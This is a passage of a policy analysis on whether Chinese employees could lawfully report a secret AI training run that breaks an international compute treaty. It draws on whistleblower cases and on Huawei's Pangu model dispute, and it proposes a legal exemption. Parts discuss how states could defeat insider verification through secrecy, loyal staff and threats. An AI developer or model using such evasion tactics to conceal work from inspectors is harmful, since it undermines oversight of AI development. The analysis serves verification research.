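Under the market regulator's rules on complaints and reports, local offices handle reports in their own areas. Most companies likewise report network incidents to the provincial cyberspace office, which must notify Beijing within an hour only if the incident is major. The engineer's report could therefore reach officials who answer to the government that is protecting the company. To justify a delay, those officials could cite the 2019 opinions, which instruct regulators to be tolerant towards new technologies and to allow some an "observation period". The same passage requires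 strict supervision where the potential risks are great, but the local office would decide which instruction applied.

The engineer could write to a national office instead. That office might pass the report back to the city to investigate, and a local official could then warn the company. Such a warning is punishable, but national authorities would first have to learn of it. City officials might also classify records of the run, which would make emailing them to Beijing a leak.

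China has dealt with a similar problem in environmental protection. Rules issued in 2019 provide for a central body that inspects provincial Party committees and governments as well as large state companies. The inspectors also take complaints from the public, which lets an informant avoid the local office. A central inspectorate for AI could do the same. It would need to pay any rewards itself, because under the environment ministry's 2020 guidance, mainly city-level bureaus reward people who report polluters.

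The older protections for people who report officials would be the most useful in this case. If a city official had taken a bribe to hide the run, the engineer could report the official to a supervisory commission. People who report officials' crimes under their own names can normally receive up to 200,000 yuan, or 500,000 for an important contribution, according to Chambers' *Anti-Corruption 2026*. If the official retaliated, Article 254 would apply. But the engineer would need evidence against the official, and logs that show only the number of chips would not provide it.

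### If Beijing approved the run

Article 41 would formally still apply to a state-approved breach, since it covers state organs that break the law as well as individual officials. But the leadership could have exempted the company under Chinese law, and the run would then breach the treaty without breaking any domestic rule.

Even if the run was illegal, a regulator could not easily punish a company for doing what the regulator's own superiors had approved. Without a punishment, the engineer would get no reward under the 2021 measures. The office that took the report would still have a duty to keep the engineer's identity confidential, but if the logs were a state secret, its staff could treat the report as a suspected leak and send it to the investigators. Reporting would also reveal to the authorities that the engineer knew about the breach and objected to it, which could be reason enough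 for them to stop the engineer from travelling abroad.

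## Insiders who went public: SARS, Wuhan and Huawei's Pangu model

Some Chinese insiders have tried official channels without success, and others have gone straight to colleagues, journalists or the internet. The best-documented cases come from the SARS outbreak of 2003, the first weeks of COVID-19 in Wuhan, and Huawei. None of these insiders reported a treaty breach, but their cases show what officials and companies do to people who embarrass them, which is hard to learn from the statutes.

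### Jiang Yanyong and the SARS count

In early April 2003, Chinese officials were playing down the spread of SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease. The health minister said on 3 April that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a senior surgeon at the army's No. 301 Hospital in Beijing, knew this was false because colleagues had told him that another military hospital in the city had 60 SARS patients.

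Jiang described this in a signed letter of about 800 words, according to LAist's *Jiang Yanyong, the doctor who exposed the size of the 2003 SARS*. He sent it to Chinese state television and a Hong Kong broadcaster. Neither used it, but it reached Western news media within days. Other doctors and officials then came forward, mostly anonymously, and confirmed that there were hidden patients, according to an obituary carried by China Digital Times. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's count from 37 to 339 and dismissed the health minister and the city's mayor. Connecticut Public (2023) also credits Jiang's disclosure with prompting a World Health Organization investigation.

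The authorities do not seem to have punished Jiang for this letter, although the law would probably have allowed it. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang notes that rules from 1996 treated an outbreak of infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. Jiang had revealed cases that the ministry was hiding, and the information had reached foreigners, so prosecutors could have considered the charge they later used against the journalist Shi Tao, supplying state secrets abroad. But by late April the government had admitted that Jiang was right and the public regarded him as a hero, so a trial would have been awkward.

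Jiang was detained a year later, for a different reason. In 2004 Jiang, who had treated victims of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, wrote to China's leaders asking the Party to reassess its verdict on the protests. The letter appeared online in early March, according to the Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Chinese Authorities Free Dr. Jiang Yanyong from House Arrest* (2005). On 1 June, three days before the crackdown's 15th anniversary, the authorities detained Jiang and his wife, Hua Zhongwei, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *A Petition Letter for Doctor Jiang Yanyong* (2004).

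Jiang returned home on 19 July under what Human Rights Watch's *China whistleblowing doctor home not free* (2004) calls a "gag-and-travel order". He could speak only to his patients, and only about medical matters, and his hospital had to approve any personal travel. The house arrest lasted about eight months. In 2007 the authorities stopped him from going to the United States to accept a human rights award, according to Hong Kong Free Press' *Doctor who exposed China's 2003 SARS cover-up dies at 91* (2023). They do not appear to have announced a charge, so the legal ground for the detention is unknown.

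The two letters are useful to compare because the same respected army doctor signed both. The first exposed a false figure that the leadership could blame on two officials, while the second challenged a decision that the leadership still defended.

### Li Wenliang's message in Wuhan

Li Wenliang was an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital. On 30 December 2019, after seeing a patient's laboratory report, he told a private chat group of former classmates that seven people linked to a seafood market had SARS and were in isolation at the hospital. He asked the group to warn their families but not to spread the message. Later that evening he wrote in a correction that the virus was a coronavirus, the family that includes SARS, but that its exact type was still unknown. Screenshots showing Li's name soon spread online.

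On 1 January 2020 the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours about the outbreak. Two days later, officers at a local police station made Li sign a letter of reprimand. It accused him of making false statements that seriously disturbed social order, in breach of the Public Security Administration Punishments Law. The law allowed up to 10 days' detention for spreading rumours, but Li received only the reprimand. The police did not need to show that the information was secret or that a foreigner had received it.

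Li went back to work, caught the virus and died on 7 February. Chinese social media filled with grief and anger, and the National Supervisory Commission, the central anti-corruption agency, sent investigators to Wuhan the same day. On 19 March they reported that the reprimand was improper and that the police had not followed correct procedure. The Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand, 76 days after issuing it. They also apologised to Li's family and disciplined two officers. The investigators stressed that Li was a Party member and not an opponent of the system, so they were not endorsing leaks in general.

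It is hard to tell how much difference Li's message made. Other people leaked the city health commission's internal notices the same evening, and the commission publicly announced 27 cases on 31 December. The message may have led some doctors to protect themselves sooner. The police's treatment of Li probably had the opposite effect on others, because state television had repeated the police announcement about rumours.

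### Zhang Yongzhen and the virus genome

Zhang Yongzhen, a virologist in Shanghai, and his team had worked out the virus's complete genetic sequence from a Wuhan patient's sample by 5 January 2020. He promptly warned the health authorities that the virus resembled SARS. But a national order of 3 January forbade laboratories to publish information about the virus without permission. On 11 January Zhang agreed to let Edward Holmes, a collaborator at the University of Sydney, post the sequence on an open website. Researchers abroad began using it within days to design tests and vaccines.

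On 12 January the Shanghai health authorities ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification". The South China Morning Post reported the following month that they had given no specific reason to the centre that housed it, so the legal ground is unclear. Officials never publicly confirmed that the closure was a punishment, but its timing and the order of 3 January make this plausible. China also shared sequences of the virus with the World Health Organization on 12 January, so the government no longer wanted to withhold them. Zhang later denied that the laboratory had closed for long.

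Zhang's case is the most like the engineer's of the epidemic cases. Both involve technical data from ordinary work, and Zhang deliberately let a foreigner publish his. But he had an advantage the engineer would lack, because scientists everywhere could use the sequence immediately and nobody could plausibly call it a threat to China.

### The outside analysis of Huawei's model

The first evidence in the AI case came from a model that anyone could download, Pangu Pro MoE, which Huawei released on 30 June 2025. It is a language model with 72 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. "MoE" stands for mixture of experts, a design that divides part of the model into many sections and uses only a few of them for each piece of text. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend chips. The claim mattered beyond the company because China was looking for alternatives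 to Nvidia's chips, as The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* explains.

On 4 July a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub, an American code-sharing website. Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had built its Pangu model from Qwen-2.5 14B, a smaller model made by Alibaba. They thought Huawei had "upcycled" Qwen by copying its parameters into a larger mixture-of-experts model and then training that model further.

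The group compared models using their attention matrices, the tables of parameters that a model uses to relate words to one another. Each layer has four. The group calculated the standard deviation of the parameters in each matrix, which measures how widely they are spread. Repeating this for every layer gave four curves per model, one for each type of matrix. The group then put the curves on a common scale and calculated the correlation between those of two models. A correlation of 1 would mean that the curves rose and fell together exactly.

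For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen-2.5 14B, the four correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs of models scored between 0.3 and 0.7, although some pairs within Alibaba's Qwen family reached 0.9. The curves also stayed nearly the same in models that developers acknowledge building from older ones, including an Alibaba model upcycled from a smaller Qwen.

Zhang (2025), in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*, reports that some Chinese commenters thought the spread of the parameters was too little information to judge whether two models were related. The objection is fair in principle, since the method reduces billions of parameters to a few short curves. But Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, report that in later testing the method was 99.6 per cent accurate on a benchmark for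 detecting related models. The 0.927 figure is therefore good evidence of a connection, though a benchmark result cannot prove what happened inside Huawei.

HonestAGI also pointed to a copyright notice in Huawei's published code that named Alibaba's Qwen team. This is much weaker evidence, because a developer can reuse another company's code and still train the parameters from scratch.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, the division responsible for the model, denied the claim on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The lab said that some basic components used open-source code, with the required notices (Zhang, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, 2025). This explanation accounts for the copyright notice but not the similar curves.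 HonestAGI's analysis soon disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

### The anonymous Pangu account

In the early hours of 6 July 2025, a day after the denial, someone who claimed to work on the Pangu team at Noah's Ark Lab finished a long account in Chinese, *盘古之殇* ("The Sorrow of Pangu"), and posted it on GitHub. To prove that they were an insider, the author named managers, explained the team's internal code names and described weekends spent working in Suzhou, including an afternoon tea with crayfish.

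The author alleged that another group, the Small Model Laboratory, had repeatedly taken competitors' models, trained them further and presented them as Huawei's own work. The account gives three main examples:

- **The second version of a model with 135 billion parameters.** The author said it came from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 110B. The earlier Pangu model had 107 layers and the new one had only 82, and its code still used the name "Qwen". Huawei supplied it to outside customers.
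- **Pangu Pro MoE.** The author agreed with HonestAGI that it came from Qwen-2.5 14B, and had heard from colleagues that the group had deliberately trained on bad data to hide the resemblance.
- **A model with 718 billion parameters.** The group allegedly started from DeepSeek-V3 and loaded the parameters from a folder that still had DeepSeek's name on it.

The author criticised a group of managers, not all of Huawei's researchers. According to the account, the author's own team really did train a 135-billion-parameter model and another 718-billion-parameter model from scratch on Ascend chips. The author was proud of this and hoped that Huawei's chips would one day match Nvidia's, so the account supported the national aim of making China less dependent on American hardware.

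Before the GitHub post, according to its author, colleagues had wanted to report the first relabelled model to "BCG", apparently Huawei's business conduct office, but managers stopped them. The author said more senior managers later found out and did nothing because the good results also benefited them. If this is true, internal reporting failed because managers who could have acted gained from the misconduct.

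The author had legal reasons to worry. The account, posted on a foreign website, disclosed layer counts, failed training runs and other technical details that Huawei could call commercial secrets. The exception for exposing illegal acts to a state organ does not cover public posts. Huawei could also have complained to the police that the claims were false and had damaged its reputation.

The author attached no internal records, saying they feared being caught through the company's information security systems. This makes the account harder to check. Readers can compare Pangu Pro MoE with Qwen, but they cannot verify the folder names or the managers' decision to block a report.

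### What happened afterwards

No public investigation appears to have confirmed or disproved the account. Alibaba had not commented by 7 July 2025. Huawei's denial came before the account and responded only to HonestAGI, so it did not address the claims about the other two models. The February 2026 version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper still lists Pangu Pro MoE among "models of unclear origin". *INSIDE AI #16*, a newsletter from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, describes the account's author only as a "self-described employee".

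Some later events are consistent with the account but do not confirm it. Wang Yunhe, who directed Noah's Ark Lab and whose group the author accused, left Huawei in March 2026 after nearly nine years. DIGITIMES's *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy* reports that Wang founded a start-up but does not attribute the departure to the account. Another DIGITIMES headline, *Huawei's PanguLM comeback hinges on Richard Yu after credibility hit* (2026), suggests the dispute did some lasting damage to the model's reputation.

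In September 2026 Huawei published the training code for a newer model, openPangu-2.0, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). The code may help outsiders understand how Huawei trains its current models, but it cannot show where the parameters of the 2025 model came from.

Even less is known about the author. They expected Huawei to look for them and promised to post regularly to show that they were safe. In the first update, they wrote that the company seemed to be checking and collecting lists of names. In later posts, they repeated that they were safe, pointed readers to support from colleagues, defended the team's work on Ascend chips and criticised Wang's group for knowing little about training data. In the last update, they said they would post less often. There appears to be no public report of an arrest, lawsuit or dismissal.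 The author had already decided to resign, so a quiet departure from Huawei would not reveal whether the company had identified them.

### Li Hongyuan's 251 days in detention

Li Hongyuan's case suggests why the Pangu author was afraid. Li had worked for Huawei for more than 12 years and, by his account, reported his department internally for inflating its sales figures. He told the Chinese outlet Jiemian that Huawei then asked him to resign, according to Sixth Tone's *Huawei Breaks Silence After Sending Former Employee to Jail*. Li left in January 2018. In March his department paid him 300,000 yuan in severance from a secretary's personal bank account.

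Police broke into Li's home in Shenzhen on 16 December 2018 and detained him, at first on suspicion of embezzlement. They changed the accusation to extortion about two weeks later. Huawei claimed that Li had threatened to tell senior management about the exaggerated figures unless he received about 300,000 yuan. The main evidence was the record of the bank transfer.

Li's wife found a two-hour recording he had made of the severance talks and gave it to prosecutors. They released him for lack of evidence in August 2019, after 251 days in detention, and in November awarded him 107,522 yuan in compensation, about 428 yuan a day. Huawei did not apologise. It said it respected the authorities' decisions and that Li was free to sue.

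Li spent more than eight months in detention while police investigated whether his payment from Huawei was hush money, as the company claimed, or ordinary severance, as he said. The prosecution did not depend on whether the sales figures were secret or whether Li's internal report was accurate. There is no proof that Huawei complained in revenge for the report.

The report about sales figures had no publicly known effect. Li's detention attracted far more attention, and internet users posted "251" as code for what Huawei had done. Global Voices reports that Chinese platforms deleted many posts about the case, and that while detained, Li met other former Huawei employees who faced similar accusations.

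An engineer in dispute with an employer could easily make the same mistake. If the engineer mentioned the hidden training run while negotiating severance and the company paid extra, the company could later call the payment blackmail. Keeping the two matters separate and recording any negotiations would be safer, though the engineer might still be in detention when someone found the recording.

### What varied between the cases

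| Disclosure | Whom or what it embarrassed | Was the person named? | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Yanyong's 2003 letter | The health ministry and Beijing's city government | Yes | No known punishment |
| Jiang Yanyong's 2004 letter | The Party leadership | Yes | Detention, then house arrest |
| Li Wenliang's message | Wuhan officials | Yes, once screenshots spread | A police reprimand, later withdrawn |
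| Zhang Yongzhen's genome | Health officials who had restricted publication | Yes | Closure of the laboratory, with no public reason |
| The Pangu account | Huawei managers | No | None publicly known |
| Li Hongyuan's internal report | A Huawei department | Yes | Loss of a job; detention on a complaint by Huawei |

None of the known punishments followed a conviction for espionage or leaking state secrets. Police used a rule on rumours against Li Wenliang and an extortion complaint against Li Hongyuan. The authorities gave no public legal ground for detaining Jiang or closing Zhang's laboratory. An engineer who checked only the secrecy laws would have missed these risks.

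Public danger helped the doctors mainly because it soon became impossible to hide. SARS and COVID-19 patients kept arriving at hospitals whatever officials said. A hidden training run might cause no visible harm for months, so the government or the company could keep denying it. Huawei did something similar in 2025, when it issued one denial and then waited for attention to fade.

Reports were easier to believe when insiders gave their names, but those insiders were also easier to punish. Journalists could check who Jiang was and ask him questions. The Pangu author is not known to have been punished, but outsiders still cannot confirm that they worked for Huawei. The engineer's logs could make up for some of the credibility lost by staying anonymous, but they would also make the engineer easier to trace.

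Insiders also benefited when the national leadership was willing to blame someone else. Central investigators could correct Li Wenliang's reprimand with little political damage by disciplining two local police officers. The blame could also fall on a national official, as when Jiang's first letter embarrassed a minister and the leadership chose to dismiss him. When Jiang criticised the leadership's own position on 1989, it had nobody else to blame.

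These are only a few famous cases, and they probably make going public look more promising than it is. The public is much less likely to hear about insiders whom a company or the police stopped before they could publish.

### Why the Pangu case is a poor guide to a state-approved breach

The Pangu case is the most useful precedent for a breach that a company has concealed. An engineer could post an anonymous account of the 50,000 chips without the logs, just as the Pangu author left out internal records. Regulators who had not known about the run could then inspect the data centre. The company might deny everything and look for the engineer, but Beijing would have a reason to want the truth. The engineer still could not count on quick protection, since the inquiry that cleared Li Wenliang came only after his death.

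Without documents, the engineer's account would be less convincing than the Pangu one. Huawei had published its model, so outsiders could compare it with Alibaba's. A company that hid a training run would be unlikely to publish the model, and outsiders couldn't determine the number of chips by downloading it anyway. The engineer would therefore have a greater need to release the logs, which would increase both the legal risk and the chance of being traced.

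A state-approved breach would also change who was looking for the author. Huawei had commercial reasons to find the person who wrote the Pangu account, but it could not classify the information, obtain messages from an internet company or stop a suspect at the border, and would have had to persuade officials to do so. If the government had approved the run, the post would have embarrassed the officials who had those powers.

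Chinese officials would also have a stronger legal case against someone who posted about a state-approved training run that broke a treaty. The Pangu author described a dispute in which the apparent victims, Alibaba and DeepSeek, were Chinese companies, and revealed no government decision. A post about the training run would tell foreign governments about a treaty violation, so officials could more easily call the information intelligence or a state secret. The closest precedents would be the cases of Shi Tao and Fan Baolin, who received long sentences for sending confidential government policies to groups abroad.

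## What AI treaty proposals would require of Chinese law

Some treaty proposals rely on employees to check their company's declarations, meet inspectors in private and report violations without being punished. Several of these steps could be crimes in China today. If China signed such a treaty without changing its statutes, it could still prosecute employees for taking them.

### How the reporting schemes would work

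Baker and colleagues describe the most detailed scheme. Employees would talk to inspectors in person, because encrypted messages do not protect people who are on camera or whose computers the state has tampered with. The meetings would take place in a building that the inspectors had secured, perhaps a small office near the company. The treaty would require the company to send relevant staff there regularly, so a visit would not in itself mark anyone as an informant. All visits would be the same length, since a longer one would suggest that the employee had something to report.

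During the visit, employees could check what their company had told the inspectors. The company would load its declarations, including its training code and the computing power assigned to each project, onto a computer. A company representative and an inspector would supervise, but neither could see the screen or keyboard. The inspectors could take away only a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the files, which they could use to check whether the company had given its staff the same declarations it had made elsewhere.

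The engineer would read that the company had used 20,000 chips, know that the true number was 50,000, and tell the inspectors that the declaration was false. No logs would have to leave the company, so the engineer could not be accused of copying files, but a spoken answer can still reveal a secret. Zheng, the former chip engineer convicted in Shanghai, passed on information in a telephone interview.

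The company and the inspectors would agree beforehand on the questions and on what employees could disclose. An employee could describe a violation in enough detail for an investigation, but could not hand over models, data or code. If an inspector pressed for more, the employee could tell the company. This would help protect trade secrets, but it would also give managers an excuse to ask employees what was said in the interview.

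Large companies could send only their most relevant staff, since the chipmaker TSMC and Amazon's cloud business, for example, each have about 100,000 employees. Inspectors could use publications and social media to check that a company had sent the right people. If it sent impostors, one of them might report the deception.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has focused more on protecting informants. Its report *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes reporting channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would bar governments from prosecuting, imprisoning or restricting the movement of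 people who report violations in good faith. It would also void any confidentiality clause that prevented a report, and offer informants and their families asylum.

Some of the draft's provisions conflict. The treaty's technical body would have to protect informants' identities, but it would also have to give the United States and China all the information it received, unfiltered. China would therefore see the engineer's evidence, which could identify the engineer even without a name. The United States would see it too, and under the draft, each country's verification work would build on its intelligence agencies. A Chinese prosecutor might therefore see little difference between reporting to this body and reporting to American intelligence.

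The draft would also let a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) repeats the suggestion. An official in the room might stop an inspector from bullying the researcher or asking for trade secrets, but few people would expose a state-approved breach in front of an official from that state. Holding the interview in a neutral location would not help much if the official came too.

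Scher also suggests financial rewards, citing the American securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The institute warns in its notes on the 2025 draft that such rewards might look like paying citizens to defect. In China, they could also make an insider's report look more like espionage.

### How a state could defeat the scheme

Harack, Trager and colleagues are more sceptical in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They consider a scheme designed to reveal as little as possible, in which each employee travels to a neutral facility and gives a single yes-or-no answer. The system would combine many answers before either side saw the result. A state could still hide the violation from the participating employees, or select only loyal ones. It could also threaten their families, or convince them that it would identify any informant.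 Inspectors could not prove that nobody had made such a threat.

A simple calculation illustrates the problem. If *n* employees know of a breach, and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, then:

chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 40 employees each have a 2 per cent chance of reporting, the chance that at least one does is about 55 per cent. That falls to about 10 per cent if the state confines the knowledge to five people, and to about 8 per cent if all 40 know but threats reduce each person's chance of reporting to 0.2 per cent. These inputs are invented, and the calculation assumes that employees decide independently. Real employees would not, since the same threat could silence all of them.

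Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblower schemes can be useful in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not for military or secret government projects. A private Chinese AI company falls between the two. A company hiding a breach from Beijing would have fewer ways to silence its staff than a government would, so these schemes should work better when a company conceals a breach than when the state approves it.

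Even an unreliable insider-reporting scheme might be worth having alongside other checks. In one example, a state has a 20 per cent chance of evading one check and a 5 per cent chance of evading another. If the checks are independent, its chance of evading both is 1 per cent.

### Does a treaty override a Chinese statute?

A treaty does not automatically override China's secrecy and espionage laws. The constitution does not specify whether treaties or statutes prevail, but some statutes do. For example, the Civil Procedure Law gives priority to a treaty in civil cases with a foreign element, unless China has made a reservation. The State Secrets Law, the Counter-Espionage Law and the Criminal Law's articles on passing information abroad contain no similar rule.

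Both sides can find arguments in the Foreign Relations Law of 2023. South China Morning Post's *Will Beijing’s new ‘umbrella law’ deepen uncertainty for foreign companies in China?* quotes its promise to "fulfil in good faith" China's treaty obligations, along with a rule that treaties may not conflict with the constitution. The Chinese law firm Global Law Office (2023) explained that the draft law reflected existing practice, in which China applies treaties by passing or amending laws, or through judicial interpretations and official guidance. Article 31 of the final law keeps the draft's rule that applying a treaty must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interests. A prosecutor could therefore argue that an AI treaty did not protect a report that endangered national security.

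The engineer's lawyer could reply that the legislature ratified the treaty after passing the secrecy laws, so the newer and more specific rule should prevail. This argument is reasonable but unsafe to rely on, because Chinese courts directly apply treaties mainly in civil and commercial disputes, and there appears to be no public case in which a treaty defeated a state secrets charge.

China could settle the question in advance, during ratification. Under the treaty-procedure law of the National People's Congress (1990), treaties that are inconsistent with Chinese statutes need ratification by the legislature's Standing Committee. The Standing Committee can also amend those statutes, so it could ratify the treaty and remove the conflict at the same meeting.

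Without an amendment, the inspectors would have better protection than their informants. The Foreign Relations Law reaffirms the immunities of international organisations and their officials, according to WilmerHale's *China Rolls Out Foreign Relations Law* (2023). A Chinese engineer has no such immunity. NPC Observer's *China’s Foreign Relations Law* (2023) notes that citizens must protect the country's "sovereignty, security, dignity, honor, and interests" in dealings with foreigners. Officials could easily argue that exposing a treaty violation had damaged China's honour.

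China's legislature may also want an AI treaty to include an escape clause similar to the one in its revised Foreign Trade Law. That law lets the government act outside trade treaties when it considers that their dispute settlement system "cannot work properly", according to Covington's *China Amends Foreign Trade Law to Expand Countermeasure Toolkit* (2026). The existing rule does not apply to AI inspections.

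### Approval to hand over data

Three other statutes require official approval before people or companies in China give certain material to foreign authorities:

- **Data Security Law, Article 36 (2021).** Organisations and individuals need approval to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies.
- **Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 (2021).** Those who control personal information need approval to give it to the same kinds of bodies.
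- **International Criminal Judicial Assistance Law, Article 4 (2018).** Organisations and individuals in China need approval to provide evidence or assistance to foreign countries for criminal proceedings.

A treaty body that China had joined would probably not count as a foreign authority under the two data laws. They use the word *waiguo*, "of a foreign country", and an organisation with China as a member does not belong to another country. The Counter-Espionage Law uses the broader word *jingwai*, "outside the borders", so the same body could be foreign under that law but not under the data laws.

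Officials could make a stronger case if the body passed reports to a foreign government. The institute's draft would send all reports to Washington, so officials could say the engineer had indirectly given data to American law enforcement. The judicial-assistance law also applies by analogy to cooperation with international organisations in criminal matters. That law should not affect an ordinary inspection but could apply if inspectors collected evidence for a trial.

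Individuals responsible for breaking Article 36 can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 500,000 yuan if the consequences are serious. This is much less frightening than a conviction for supplying secrets abroad, but the breach could also help officials show that the engineer had provided information "illegally", which is an element of espionage.

The treaty could grant standing approval for defined types of report, because both data laws require officials to handle foreign requests in accordance with China's treaties. Without standing approval, the engineer would have to tell the Chinese government about each report before the inspectors received it, which would ruin the scheme. Removing colleagues' names from the evidence would also avoid most problems with personal information.

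Signing the treaty would remove few of the other obstacles:

| Proposed step | Main legal obstacle in China | Would signing be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Read the company's declaration | Staff may lack permission to see classified parts | Probably, if nothing is classified |
| Meet inspectors in China | Officers could treat contact with them as collusion and question the employee afterwards | No |
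| Meet inspectors abroad | Officials could refuse travel approval or impose an exit ban | No |
| Say that the declaration is false | The answer could reveal a state secret, intelligence or a commercial secret | No |
| Hand over logs | The same laws apply, and data approval may be necessary | Only for data approval |
| Remain anonymous | Colleagues and companies must help investigators | No |
| Accept a reward | Officials could treat it as foreign funding or illegal gain | No |

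### Precedents in chemical weapons and public health

China already accepts foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined in 1997. Each member must set up a national authority to deal with the treaty's inspection body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. China's is an office in the industry ministry. A Chinese chemical worker with a concern therefore has an obvious domestic office to contact, but the convention gives the worker no protected right to contact inspectors.

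Scher cites the inspectors' right to interview staff as a precedent for AI. But under the convention, representatives of the inspected state must be present and can object to questions they consider irrelevant. Such interviews might work when a company has hidden a breach from the state, because the official would want to know the truth. If the state had approved the breach, however, an engineer with evidence of it would have to accuse the government in front of its own representative.

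The convention is stronger on what happens after someone reports a suspected violation. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The organisation's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters vote that excludes the accusing and accused states. According to Scher, no country has used this right.

The institute modelled its AI inspections on this procedure but made them much easier to block. Under the draft agreement, an inspection would need the consensus of an executive council that included China. China could therefore veto an inspection even after the engineer had taken all the risks of reporting a state-approved breach. *Article X*, a parallel version of the text from If Anyone Builds It, would require only a majority. But the institute proposes that the council initially include only the United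 States and China, so China could still block an inspection under majority rule.

The International Health Regulations come closer to allowing insider reports. Governments revised them in 2005, after the SARS cover-up, and Article 9 lets the World Health Organization (WHO) use information from unofficial sources. The WHO can therefore consider a doctor's warning even if the health ministry has reported nothing. Before acting, it must assess the information and ask the country concerned to verify it. The country should give an initial reply within 24 hours, but China took about two days to answer the WHO's request about Wuhan in January 2020.

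Under the health rules, the WHO must share the information with member states and can keep its source confidential only where this is "duly justified". An AI treaty would need to keep sources confidential unless they agreed to be identified. Article 9 also binds the WHO, not the police in the doctor's own country, so it would not have prevented the Wuhan police from reprimanding Li Wenliang.

The draft agreement's notes point out that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspections under it also would not protect an informant from their own government. China has accepted inspectors and the use of unofficial information in other fields, but an exemption for informants would be new.

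### A minimum exemption

A useful exemption would have to come from the legislature. The Standing Committee would not need to rewrite each law separately. In 2018 it amended six laws in a single decision, and it could do something similar here. In plain words, the decision would have to contain at least these four rules:

1. **Protected reports.** Anyone who has learned through work of a suspected breach of the computing limit may report it to the treaty body. The report may include the number, type and location of the chips, how efficiently and for how long they ran, the size of the training run, and any false statement to inspectors. It may not include model parameters, training data, source code or military plans. A mistaken report is protected if the person had reasonable grounds for it.
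2. **No offence.** Making a protected report, or helping someone to make one, does not violate the laws on state secrets, espionage, intelligence, data or commercial secrets. This applies even if officials have classified the information or classify it later.
3. **Freedom to travel.** No authority may impose an exit ban or refuse travel approval because of a protected report or an interview with the treaty body. The same applies to the person's family.
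4. **No search for the source.** No authority or employer may try to identify the person, question staff about their meetings with inspectors, or search records and devices for that purpose.

The engineer could make a complete report with four numbers: how many chips the company used, their peak speed, their efficiency and how long they ran. Inspectors could then ask to see the data centre or its power records, so they would not need the engineer's original logs.

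The exemption should also address reports that accidentally include too much. If one line of an otherwise permitted report contained source code, prosecutors might claim that the whole report had lost its protection. To prevent this, the treaty body could delete the extra material and the exemption could still cover the rest. Someone who deliberately sent a complete model would get no protection.

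China would be more likely to accept the exemption if it covered reports to only one named recipient. The draft agreement would protect reports to any member government, so a Chinese engineer could report directly to the US government. China is very unlikely to agree to that. It would be more likely to accept a treaty body as the recipient if that body had Chinese staff and did not pass raw reports to foreign intelligence agencies. The body could still tell member states that it had credible evidence of a breach and wanted an inspection.

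Beijing might want the engineer to report to a Chinese regulator first. This could be quicker than involving foreigners if a company was concealing the breach, but if the state had approved the breach, it would warn the people responsible and give them time to hide the evidence. Letting the engineer choose where to report first would avoid this.

There is some precedent for making an otherwise illegal act lawful for verification. Harack and colleagues give the example of the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed members to make unarmed reconnaissance flights over each other's territory. But China never joined the treaty, and host countries could put their own observers on the aircraft, which made the flights much easier to accept than a private conversation with a citizen.

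### Would Beijing agree?

China's best reason to accept the exemption is that it could reveal companies that deceive the central government. A report through the treaty body could bypass local officials protecting the company and allow the central government to correct the breach before other countries retaliated.

Chinese leaders might accept some risk of leaks if Washington changed its own secrecy laws to give American engineers the same right to report a secret training run in the United States. Each government would then have to worry that its own staff might talk, which could discourage both from cheating on the treaty.

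The exemption's narrow scope should also make it less alarming to officials, because it would cover the size of a training run but not how to build the model. If they still found it too risky, the Standing Committee could begin with a trial at a few declared data centres. It tested a legal change this way in 2014, when it authorised courts in 18 cities to try a faster procedure for minor criminal cases. However, a trial limited to declared sites would not protect people who knew about hidden ones.

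China's strongest reason to refuse is the risk of espionage. Regular private meetings with leading AI engineers would give a foreign intelligence service an excellent chance to recruit them. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Chinese officials could reasonably expect something similar, particularly if American inspectors took part.

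The ban on searching for the source would make it harder to stop a spy from passing on secret software during an interview and then claiming that the conversation was protected. As a compromise, a small panel of Chinese and foreign experts could check what the treaty body had received without learning who had provided it. The panel would still not know what an employee had told an inspector privately.

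Beijing could also object on grounds of sovereignty, since the exemption would allow citizens to report their own government to an outside body and forbid the Ministry of State Security from questioning them about it. Officials might worry that people would demand the same right to report pollution, corruption or disease outbreaks. They might prefer devices that monitor chips to reports from insiders, who could seek asylum or criticise the government.

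China seems more likely to accept an exemption that covers only breaches companies hide from the state than one that also covers breaches the state has approved. But under the narrower exemption, an engineer may not know which kind of breach they are reporting, and officials could decide afterwards that the state had approved the training run, making the report a crime.

### What a signed exemption could not guarantee

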